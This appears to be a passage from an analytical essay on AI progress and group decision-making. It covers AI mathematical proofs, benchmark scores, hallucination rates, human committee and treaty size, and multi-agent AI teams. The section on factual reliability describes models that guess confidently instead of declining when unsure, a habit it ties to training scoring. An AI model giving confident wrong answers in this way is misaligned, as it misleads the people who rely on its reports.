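The Riemann proof is a more ambiguous case. Tao said in a March interview that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas (quoted by the journalist Kai Williams, 2026, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge's account fits the second description better. The argument derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, and one number theorist said it draws on most of the number theory of the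 last 50 years. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new, and guided the work to a setting where they might fit together.

Claude's contribution was still far from routine. One step of the argument transfers information between different kinds of mathematical object, and Claude suggested chaining such steps together, about a thousand of them for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge thought this alone would astonish other mathematicians, and he said Claude had far outpaced him near the end. But each step in the chain was an existing tool, so recombining existing tools may have been enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics.

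People may also have been close to some of these results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone as rumours of the AI proof spread. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, so the draft can't show that people were close to a proof.

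Lerchner's abstraction barrier is a narrower claim than Cao's, and the proofs don't refute it. The models answered questions that people had already judged worth asking, about concepts people had already defined, such as prime numbers, the zeta function and computational hardness. Forming the concept of force from observations of moving bodies is a different task, which pure mathematics doesn't test because a proof needs no instruments or experiments.

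Even so, the hypothesis now matters less to the dispute about superintelligence, because a system that could solve any problem people can state would outperform groups of experts at a very large part of their work, even if it never invented a concept of its own. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of sceptics who call each achievement unimportant once AI has managed it. Lerchner's defenders could avoid that charge by naming in advance what would change their minds. One fair test would be whether mathematicians come to use the Unique Games code, or some definition inside the Riemann proof, on other problems. This could take years to find out, since mathematicians first have to understand the proofs.

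### Long tasks and paid work

Language models can recover from their mistakes. In 2023 Yann LeCun assumed they couldn't when he argued that they must go wrong on long answers because their errors accumulate, as in the earlier table of 100-step tasks. His arithmetic is right for mistakes that are never corrected. At one such mistake per million lines, the original Riemann code would have had about a one in 36 million chance of passing. But a model working in Lean can see which lines fail and rewrite them.

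METR's tests of software tasks show the same thing. In March 2025 the best model completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By February 2026 that task length had risen to more than ten hours, though the margin of error was very wide because METR had few tasks that long. Software, like mathematics, gives models plenty of feedback on their errors. LeCun's argument still has some force for tasks without such feedback.

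Two tests show how much skill at exams can differ from the ability to do useful work. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of difficult academic questions with short, definite answers. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered.

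| Test | Best early score | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

Anthropic published both November scores when it released the model. Fable 5.2 answers about three in four exam questions correctly, but its work would fall short of the professional's in almost six out of ten freelance projects. A project can fail because one drawing doesn't match another or the client can't open a file, even if the model has all the necessary knowledge. Agents in the original study often failed for such mundane reasons.

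The freelance score has nevertheless risen more than 16-fold in 13 months. Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as other recent models, with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at about 21 per cent. Kai Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The index suggests that such a gap exists but is shrinking. It doesn't show whether skill in mathematics carries over to freelance work or developers trained their models separately for that work.

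### Knowing when to stop guessing

Models' factual reliability has improved less than optimists expected. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that models would largely stop making things up by 2025. That hasn't happened, although some models have become much better at answering "I don't know" when they lack the answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the "hallucination rate". GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 per cent in November. The October rates were 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

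Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first answers 59 per cent wrongly and the second 4 per cent, and they decline the others. That makes 236 wrong answers for the first and 16 for the second. Both would get the same mark in an exam that counts only correct answers, but a doctor or lawyer would much rather use the second. A low rate isn't enough on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and no correct answers.

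The spread in rates suggests that language models don't have to guess this often. It also gives little support to the idea that scaling stops the guessing, since Astra, one of the most capable models, has the highest rate of the four. The scoring used in training probably matters more than scale. If a task gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only raise the score, so a model will learn to guess. Developers can change the scoring without changing the architecture or adding compute.

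### Learning on the job

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that models' inability to learn from experience was the main obstacle to using them as employees. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves the next a note about what went wrong. He argued that no set of notes would teach anyone to play. Patel guessed that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any office work.

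That date is still far off, and the released models are still largely the kind he described, with frozen weights. But the notes have turned out to be more useful than his comparison suggests. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof, as Mowshowitz reports it, starts with an OpenAI result announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. If Anthropic didn't retrain Claude in those six weeks, the model must have learned about that result from its input and built on it without any change to its weights. The company hasn't described Claude's training in that period, so this evidence is only suggestive.

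Frequent retraining is another partial substitute. OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September that model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. A developer that can improve a model this much in about three weeks can regularly add skills that many users need, but it can't as easily teach the model one company's unwritten habits, which a new employee picks up in the same time.

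Models have not caught up with people at learning from little data. BabyLM, a competition for efficient language models, sets its larger limit at 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. A model with Grok 4's training compute would suit 40 trillion tokens, some 400,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the child also sees and touches things and the model learns far more facts than any child, but it still fits Sutskever's complaint about generalisation. The mathematical results don't refute that complaint, because practice in mathematics is so easy to generate.

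### Objects and kitchens

In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun made one of his best-known predictions about physical common sense. He thought that even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, because no text explains this. By the following year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Either enough text does describe such things, or the models could infer the answer from what they had read.

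Acting on this knowledge is much harder. Marcus's 2022 list also included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that prediction still stands with three years to go. A cook has to judge the weight of a full pan, find the salt and notice that something is burning, without long pauses to reason. Transformer points out that language models still can't drive a car despite having read a great deal about driving, and that Waymo's system, which can drive, couldn't write an article.

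The lack of suitable data may explain much of this. The internet contains few recordings of ordinary household work from the worker's point of view, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook and do laundry. Simulations could provide more practice, but Google's Genie 3, which generates interactive worlds, lets an agent explore for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. If more recordings and longer simulations are enough, physical skill will be another success for scaling. LeCun expects that physical skill will also require a different learning method.

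### How much of the credit belongs to scale?

The systems behind these results combine large networks with reinforcement learning, long reasoning, many attempts and software tools. Their developers have also made unpublished changes. Their success is evidence that the combination works, as the looser reading of "scaling is enough" predicts, but it doesn't show how much the size of the network contributed.

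A model that OpenAI began training in late August made remarkable progress in mathematics, but it is unclear how much of that progress came from scale. The model may have been larger than its predecessor, had more practice on proofs or used a new learning method. A company could separate these explanations by training a small and a large model in the same way and giving both the same problems with the same allowance for reasoning. It could then keep the size fixed and change the training. No laboratory has published such a comparison for research-level mathematics.

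Competition between companies provides some weaker evidence. After OpenAI published its ten August results, Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, without internet access and with only a general prompt. However, he works for a competitor, and the model had the advantage of being given problems that someone had just solved. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns whether certain formulas need an enormous number of additions and multiplications. The two proofs gave different lower limits on that number (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). These advances probably do not depend on one company's secret invention, but they could come from a method that both companies use, such as reinforcement learning on proofs, as easily as from the size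 of their models.

Failures are just as difficult to interpret. A model may fail at a task because it is too small, because nobody has trained it for that task or because its design makes the task impossible, and one test score isn't enough to identify the cause. The share of freelance projects completed by the best agent rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent thirteen months later, and developers hadn't announced a replacement for the transformer. Yet the first score could reasonably have been taken as evidence that language models lacked something essential for such work. If larger models with more practice keep failing at about the same rate, the critics will have much better evidence of a lasting limit. None of the tests described here has shown that pattern so far.

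## How large a group of people can decide together

The argument for systems that combine many minds assumes that human groups stop improving beyond a modest size. Whether they do depends on whether the group is held back by having too much to communicate, too much to know, or members who want different things. Researchers have studied how size affects each difficulty, and their answers range from a limit of three members to no limit.

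### Cabinets of more than 20

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so talking to everyone soon becomes impossible as the group grows. If every pair needed ten minutes of conversation a month, each member of a group of ten would spend an hour and a half talking. Each member of a group of 10,000 would need about 1,670 hours, more than twice the hours in a month.

In the 1950s the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson suggested, half in jest, that a cabinet can no longer decide efficiently once it has between 19 and 22 members. Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *To how many politicians should government be left?*, tested this on 197 countries and territories. They compared the size of each cabinet, taken from a CIA directory, with the United Nations' human development index and three World Bank scores, for political stability, citizens' voice in government and government effectiveness.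 Cabinets had between 5 and 54 members, most often between 13 and 20. Countries with more than about 20 cabinet members had average scores below the world average on all four measures. The correlations with size ran from −0.73 to −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

These correlations look stronger than they are because Klimek and colleagues first averaged all the countries with the same number of ministers, which hides most of the differences between countries. Canada had 32 ministers, Australia and New Zealand had 27 each, and Sweden had 22, whereas Haiti and the Central African Republic had 18. The researchers found no link between cabinet size and a country's area or population, but they didn't rule out wealth or region as explanations, and large cabinets were most common in Africa and Asia. Bad government may also cause large cabinets. Klimek and colleagues point out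 that a cabinet seat means less where one ruler holds the real power, so such cabinets tend to grow.

They also built a simulation to explain why 20 might matter. Each minister holds one of two opinions and listens to eight colleagues, most of them close neighbours. Ministers change their minds only if at least five of those eight (more than 60 per cent) disagree with them. Five neighbours who share an opinion therefore never change their minds, because each has four allies and at most four opponents. In groups of fewer than ten, everybody listens to everybody and the group nearly always agrees. Each additional minister raises the risk of deadlock by 1.3 percentage points from ten to about 18 members, but by only 0.65 points above about 20.

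In this simulation, the risk of deadlock keeps rising past 20 members, but more slowly. Klimek and colleagues argue that a government resists new members while each one does noticeable harm and gives in to outside pressure once the harm per member shrinks, so a cabinet that has passed 20 keeps growing. This might explain why some cabinets get so big, but it doesn't show that 21 people can't reach agreement. The figure of 20 also depends on giving each minister eight contacts. When the researchers gave each minister six, the turning point moved. With eight contacts, two ministers can first have no contacts in common when the cabinet reaches about 20, which makes room for more separate coalitions. *Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008), a companion paper, also attributes the change to coalitions.

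A simulation with different assumptions gives a different limit. In *How many different parties can join into one stable government?*, politicians switch only to a neighbouring party, and they reach agreement with three parties but not four. The paper names India as a counterexample, where many more parties have governed together for years.

Governments may also accept slower decisions in return for wider representation. In 2008 the European Union planned to cut its executive, the European Commission, from 27 members to 18, just below Parkinson's limit. It later dropped the plan so that every country could keep a commissioner.

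### Juries and shared mistakes

If the difficulty is a lack of knowledge, more members can help a great deal. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about this in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent of each other. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The chance is:

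P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time, so a large group of slightly misinformed people will almost certainly be wrong.

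Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose that on one question in five, all the members have read the same misleading report, so each has a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly. On the other questions each has a 70 per cent chance. Every member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority does much worse than it would if the members' errors were independent.

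| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Adding members cannot raise the second group above 80 per cent, because they all read the same report. Other sources of information would help more.

Discussion can spread both knowledge and mistakes. *Model of human collective decision-making in complex environments* (Carbone and Giannoccaro, 2015) simulated six people making 12 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 4,096 possible combinations. The effect of each decision depended on some of the others, and each person understood only about half of the decisions. When the members felt no pressure to agree, they stuck to whatever looked best from their own limited point of view, and the group did badly. Moderate pressure made them copy colleagues who had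 found something better. Strong pressure made them agree quickly on a worse combination, because they stopped looking for better ones.

A group of specialists also needs people who can judge what each specialist proposes. Zafeiris, Koman and colleagues (2016), in *Phenomenological theory of collective decision-making*, simulated groups of ten people facing a problem with 14 parts. Members proposed solutions to each part and rated each other's proposals, and an algorithm searched for the mix of skills that gave the best results for its cost. The best groups had a specialist for every part, and the specialists also knew something about the other parts. Members who knew nothing about a subject rated proposals almost at random. An excellent grid engineer is of limited use to a climate committee if no other member can judge the engineer's proposals.

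### What happens when people work together

In experiments on group size, many researchers compare a group with the best of an equal number of people who worked alone. A group of three that beats the average person hasn't necessarily gained anything from working together, because three people working separately will usually include one who does better than average.

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) used this stricter comparison in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*. They asked people to assign students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and the assignments had to follow rules, such as keeping two particular students out of adjacent rooms. The researchers made the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient person working alone on the hard versions, but not on the easy ones. MIT Sloan (2021) explains that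 the burdens of teamwork, such as talking and uneven effort, stayed about the same while the benefits of dividing the work grew. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* reports that the groups' solutions became worse as the task got harder, but their greater speed more than made up for it.

Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, adapted the task for groups of three on video calls, where the earlier participants had only exchanged text messages. In contrast to the earlier results, groups did better than individuals on easy tasks (100 per cent of the possible points against 94) and worse on hard ones (90 per cent against 94), though the difference on hard tasks just missed statistical significance. The study had only 14 groups, made up of 42 people. It didn't measure time, so it can't contradict the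 earlier finding about speed, but it gives a reason to doubt that groups always do better on harder problems.

Even two people can perform worse together than alone. Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, had 195 people classify photographs of animals from a national park in Mozambique, alone or in pairs. Some had first trained on antelopes, which are hard to tell apart. Pairs worked more slowly than individuals throughout. Trained people who worked alone improved their accuracy at naming the species by 40 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent for pairs in which both were trained. Collaboration helped in one case, when an untrained person worked with a trained partner. These pairs named the species more accurately than untrained people working alone or with each other.

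*The Task Space* helps to explain why such studies disagree. In its experiment, 1,231 people worked on 20 different tasks at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. The groups did better than a randomly chosen solo worker in 93 per cent of the conditions, but better than the best of an equal number of solo workers in only 26 per cent. The most useful predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups excelled at unscrambling words, because once one member finds the word, the others can see that it fits. They did poorly on moral dilemmas. Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* notes that the effect of group size also depended on the task. All the tasks were short and needed little training, so they are a rough guide to government at best. But many questions in climate policy resemble the moral dilemmas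 more than the word puzzles.

Some larger teams do better than the same number of people working separately. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) gave teams of up to 32 people one hour to map typhoon damage in the Philippines from 1,567 tweets. People in the largest teams made about 30 per cent less effort than people working alone, and many complained that there were too many of them to coordinate. Yet teams of 16 or more scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both completeness and accuracy, while the pooled reports of the same number of solo workers scored 0.35. Together, the solo workers found more of the real damage, but their errors and duplicates accumulated because nobody could see or correct anyone else's entries. For groups of fewer than about eight, pooling separate work was generally better.

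Only eight teams had 16 members or more, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the experiment illustrates how to avoid the growth in pairs. A shared table and map showed what each member had done, so a member of a team of 32 didn't have to talk to the other 31.

### Groups without a common goal

The people in these experiments all wanted the same result. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about groups whose members rank the options differently. Suppose a finite group of at least two people has at least three options. Arrow considered rules that turn the members' rankings, whatever these happen to be, into a single consistent ranking for the group, with ties allowed. He proved that no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

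- If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference.

Majority voting between pairs of options meets the three conditions but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. For example, three ministers might have to choose between a carbon tax, subsidies for clean energy and a ban on coal. The first ranks them tax, subsidies, ban. The second ranks them subsidies, ban, tax, and the third ranks them ban, tax, subsidies. Two of the three prefer the tax to subsidies, two prefer subsidies to the ban, and two prefer the ban to the tax. If the ministers vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

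Arrow's theorem applies equally to groups of two and two billion, so it doesn't limit how large a group can be. The number of options matters more. If people ranked three options at random, majority voting would fail to produce a winner about 6 per cent of the time with three voters and about 9 per cent with millions. With ten options and millions of voters, it would fail about half the time. Real opinions are less random. If the options lie along a line, such as low to high tax rates, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting does produce a winner. Groups can also decide despite Arrow's theorem. Every voting rule gives up at least one of its conditions, and committees use such rules every day.

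Governments have a further difficulty, because no higher authority can hold them to a decision. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many countries can sustain an agreement that nobody enforces from outside. In the earlier example of 100 similar countries, one country's cut in emissions brings every country a benefit of 1. If the cut costs 2.5 instead of 10, a country that acts alone loses 1.5, but each country gains 97.5 if all of them act.

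Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) describe a three-stage version of the treaty game. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then jointly choose what is best for them as a group, and finally the outsiders choose for themselves. Outsiders never reduce emissions, because a reduction costs the country making it 2.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1. In a treaty with k members, each member's reduction brings the members a combined benefit of k, so they reduce emissions only if there are at least three of them.

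| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 97.5 | – | 99 |

If a treaty has three members, a country that leaves ends the treaty and loses its gain of 0.5. If it has four, a country can leave while the other three carry on, and its gain rises from 1.5 to 3. Members of every larger treaty also gain by leaving, so only a treaty of three is stable. The world's total gain from it is 292.5, which is 3 per cent of the 9,750 that full membership would bring.

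The stable treaty has three members because of the chosen cost. Barrett finds that three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are not too many for others. With the original cost of 10, for example, the stable treaty would have 11 members. But the larger treaty would help its members little. The stable size is always the first whole number above the cost, so a member never gains more than 1, whatever the treaty's size.

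Actual environmental treaties have 25 members on average, according to the University of Oslo's *Lecture Notes 3*. Some may be that large because they require little of their members. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, for instance, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The game may also underestimate how willing people are to cooperate. According to the slides from Ruhr University Bochum, some participants in experiments cooperate as long as others do, which the theory doesn't predict.

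Governments also meet repeatedly, so they can threaten to stop cooperating with a country that cheats. According to calculations in a text from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, such threats could in theory sustain full cooperation among any number of countries. The text adds that countries might not carry out the threats. If 99 countries stopped reducing emissions to punish one, they would also hurt themselves, and they would be tempted to forgive the cheat and resume cooperating.

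### Ozone, climate and plastics

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that governments can change these incentives. Its members agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so outsiders risked losing suppliers and customers. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to join knew they wouldn't act alone. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

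The ozone problem also gave governments less reason to wait for others. American officials estimated at the time that the United States would gain from cutting its use of the chemicals even if no other country did. In the treaty game, this corresponds to a cost below 1, at which a country acts without any treaty.

Negotiations on climate and plastics involve about as many countries but have gone much worse. At the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a road map for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final agreement left it out. Talks in Geneva on a plastics treaty ended without a result in August 2025. More than 100 countries wanted limits on production, but oil-producing countries refused.

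The procedure accounts for part of the difference. If members of the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can tighten existing limits for everyone by a two-thirds vote, as long as majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries agree. Climate negotiators have never agreed on a voting rule for such decisions, so they need consensus, and the plastics talks have also relied on it. If each of 190 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a group of twenty. A two-thirds vote among the 190 would be practically certain to pass even if each had only a 90 per cent chance of agreeing.

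Consensus is somewhat looser than this in practice. In 2010 the chair of the climate talks in Cancún declared an agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection. Governments also don't decide independently, and an outvoted country can refuse to ratify a treaty. Voting would therefore help most when the holdouts are few and unimportant. A plastics treaty without the largest oil producers would be easier to pass but would control less of the world's plastic.

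### Fifty thousand chess players

Markets let people work together on a scale that no committee could manage. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how, using the example of tin. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without having to know why or consult one another. But prices reflect only what people have to pay for. A factory that can release carbon dioxide for free has no reason to release less, so somebody still has to decide on a carbon tax.

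Wikipedia's volunteers have written more than seven million articles in English. Most volunteers never need to speak to each other, because an article on beetles hardly affects one on opera, and anyone who finds a mistake can correct it. Editors who disagree about an article argue on its discussion page. Wikipedia's editors also elect an arbitration committee to handle the most serious disputes over editors' behaviour. It has about 15 members, which is below Parkinson's limit.

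Mathematicians have tried something similar with a single difficult problem. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a known theorem, in a project he called Polymath. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found the core of a proof. Contributors could post half-formed ideas and leave others to develop or refute them. A later Polymath project worked on the gaps between prime numbers. Yitang Zhang had just proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart, and the project reduced this to 246 with the help of a new method from James Maynard. Polymath's groups were large for mathematics but still small, and their members could check each other's arguments.

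In 1999, more than 50,000 people played a game of chess together against Garry Kasparov, which Microsoft organised online over four months. They had a day for each move, discussed it on a public forum, and played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had never put as much effort into a game. The participants did not contribute equally. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American champion who was one of the crowd's official advisers, analysed positions with a small number of strong players, and the voters followed her recommendations for much of the game, so most participants only had to recognise good advice.

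In *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving*, Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues (2002) tested voting of this kind under controlled conditions. They had 57 students solve sliding-tile puzzles, alone and by voting on each move. On hard puzzles the voters needed about 10 moves more than the minimum, while the average student working alone needed 41 more. However, the voters weren't reliably better than the best individual. They also took more than three times as long as the average individual, partly because each round lasted until every student had voted or time ran out.

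Voting on moves works only if nearly everyone wants to win. Near the end of Kasparov's game, after a quarrel with the organisers, most votes went to a move that gave away the crowd's queen. Microsoft blamed ballot-stuffing and discarded those votes. Negotiators on plastics represent fewer than 200 governments, but they can't discard an oil producer's objection in the same way.

The number of people is therefore a poor guide to what a group can decide. Thousands can work together if they can divide the task, recognise a good answer and go ahead without everyone's consent. Three governments may be too many if each does better by leaving the effort to the others. The premise that larger groups add disagreement faster than insight is true of a body that has to discuss everything together and agree unanimously. A new voting rule, or a payment to the countries that would lose from a decision, could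 help such a body more than a more intelligent adviser would.

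## Do many AI agents together outperform one?

Some of the obstacles that hold back human groups needn't hold back groups of AI agents. Copies of one model that work for the same owner have no separate interests to protect, so they have no reason to leave the work to each other. They also exchange information much faster than people do. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) think that human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more than any one model, and the argument from copies relies on a similar hope. But copies have their own weaknesses, and some work can't be divided among them.

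### What copies share

Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. Trammell points out that copies of an AI don't need the years of education that people do, and can read each other's code and experiment logs directly. They presumably also won't leave to found a competitor, as human researchers often do.

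A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent may not know everything in a record it shares with others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single agent can draw on its whole history, while the members of a team have to compress what they have learned into messages. Any message may leave out a detail that matters later.

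Copies of an AI also share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because nobody would have answered Einstein's objections to the theory. He thinks AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, but he expects developers to make them more varied eventually, since a network is much easier to retrain than a brain.

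The simplest way to use many copies is to let each one try the whole problem and keep any answer that passes a check. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 tries will succeed about 63 per cent of the time. The table gives the result for smaller chances and more tries.

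| Chance per try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | A million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Running enough copies of a model can turn a very rare success into a near certainty, which looks like a new ability to an outsider. But extra copies don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving. A developer can't easily tell when to stop adding copies, because a thousand failures look the same whether the chance of success was one in a million or zero.

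Blind spots reduce the gain from repeated tries. Suppose a model has no chance on half of the problems and a 2 per cent chance per try on the other half. Its average is still 1 per cent per try, but the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is now only 43 per cent, and more tries can never raise it above 50 per cent.

The checker matters at least as much. Suppose one try in 100 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 100 tries produce on average one right answer and about five wrong ones that look just as good, and more tries add both in the same proportion. Checking can also take longer than trying. If an expert needs an hour to check each answer, 10,000 answers would take about five working years. In mathematics, Lean largely removes both problems. A clinical trial can check a drug, but it takes years and needs patients.

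### Work that has to wait

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours. Ninety of those hours consist of work that many agents can share, and ten consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Ten agents would finish in 19 hours and 100 agents in just under 11. Ten thousand agents would need ten hours and about half a minute. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence, n agents can speed up the job by a factor of:

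S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is a tenth, the speed can never rise more than tenfold. This assumes the agents spend no time coordinating, so real teams will do worse.

Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the factory would let them run many of the tests at once, so the share of a job that must be done in sequence can shrink as tools improve.

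An AI laboratory also cannot avoid working in sequence by trying every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each only a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers have to use the results of one experiment to choose the next, and some calculations within each training run must wait for earlier ones.

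Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks of this kind as networks of steps, in which a step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. Whenever an agent runs out of steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available one. Chai scores each run by the share of steps finished and by the value of the best step. These scores can differ a good deal, since a swarm that tries four times as many recipes for training a model has done more work, but its best recipe may be only slightly better.

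### Equal budgets

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran one of the most careful comparisons of single agents and teams. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total limit on reasoning steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. Each team consisted of copies of one model, organized in one of four ways: members worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together, worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or had a coordinator and some direct discussion.

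| Test | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read a company's filings, another the news, and a third could assess its operations before a coordinator combined their findings. Such a team scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent. Crafting an object in the video game Minecraft can't be divided in this way. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although the first two jobs took no real effort,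 and it used up its budget on messages. Across all tests and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. A team then has less room to improve the result but still has the overhead of coordination. As models get better, single agents will exceed that success rate on more everyday tasks, and teams will mainly be useful for tasks near the limit of what a model can do. A superintelligence would have to succeed at such tasks, so the average of −0.3 per cent is weak evidence about whether teams could help to produce one.

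Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The separate workers did badly partly because nothing chose the best of their answers, so the study doesn't test the strategy of making many attempts and using a reliable checker to choose among them. Kim and colleagues estimate that working separately multiplied errors by 17, compared with about four under a coordinator, but these figures measure the extra work caused by mistakes, and the share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. Their formula for predicting scores explains just over a third of the variation, although it picks the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time. The teams had at most four agents, and two of the tests used only 20 problems for each arrangement.

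Developers with enough money can give a team of agents a larger budget than a single agent. Anthropic built a research system in which one Claude model directs several others, and on the company's own test it did 90 per cent better than a single agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that this system used 3.75 times as many tokens. Some of the gain presumably came from the extra tokens, but Epoch AI argues that one agent couldn't have used so many well, because models had trouble with very long inputs. On that view, a team lets developers use more tokens on a problem after a single agent has stopped benefiting from them. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent.

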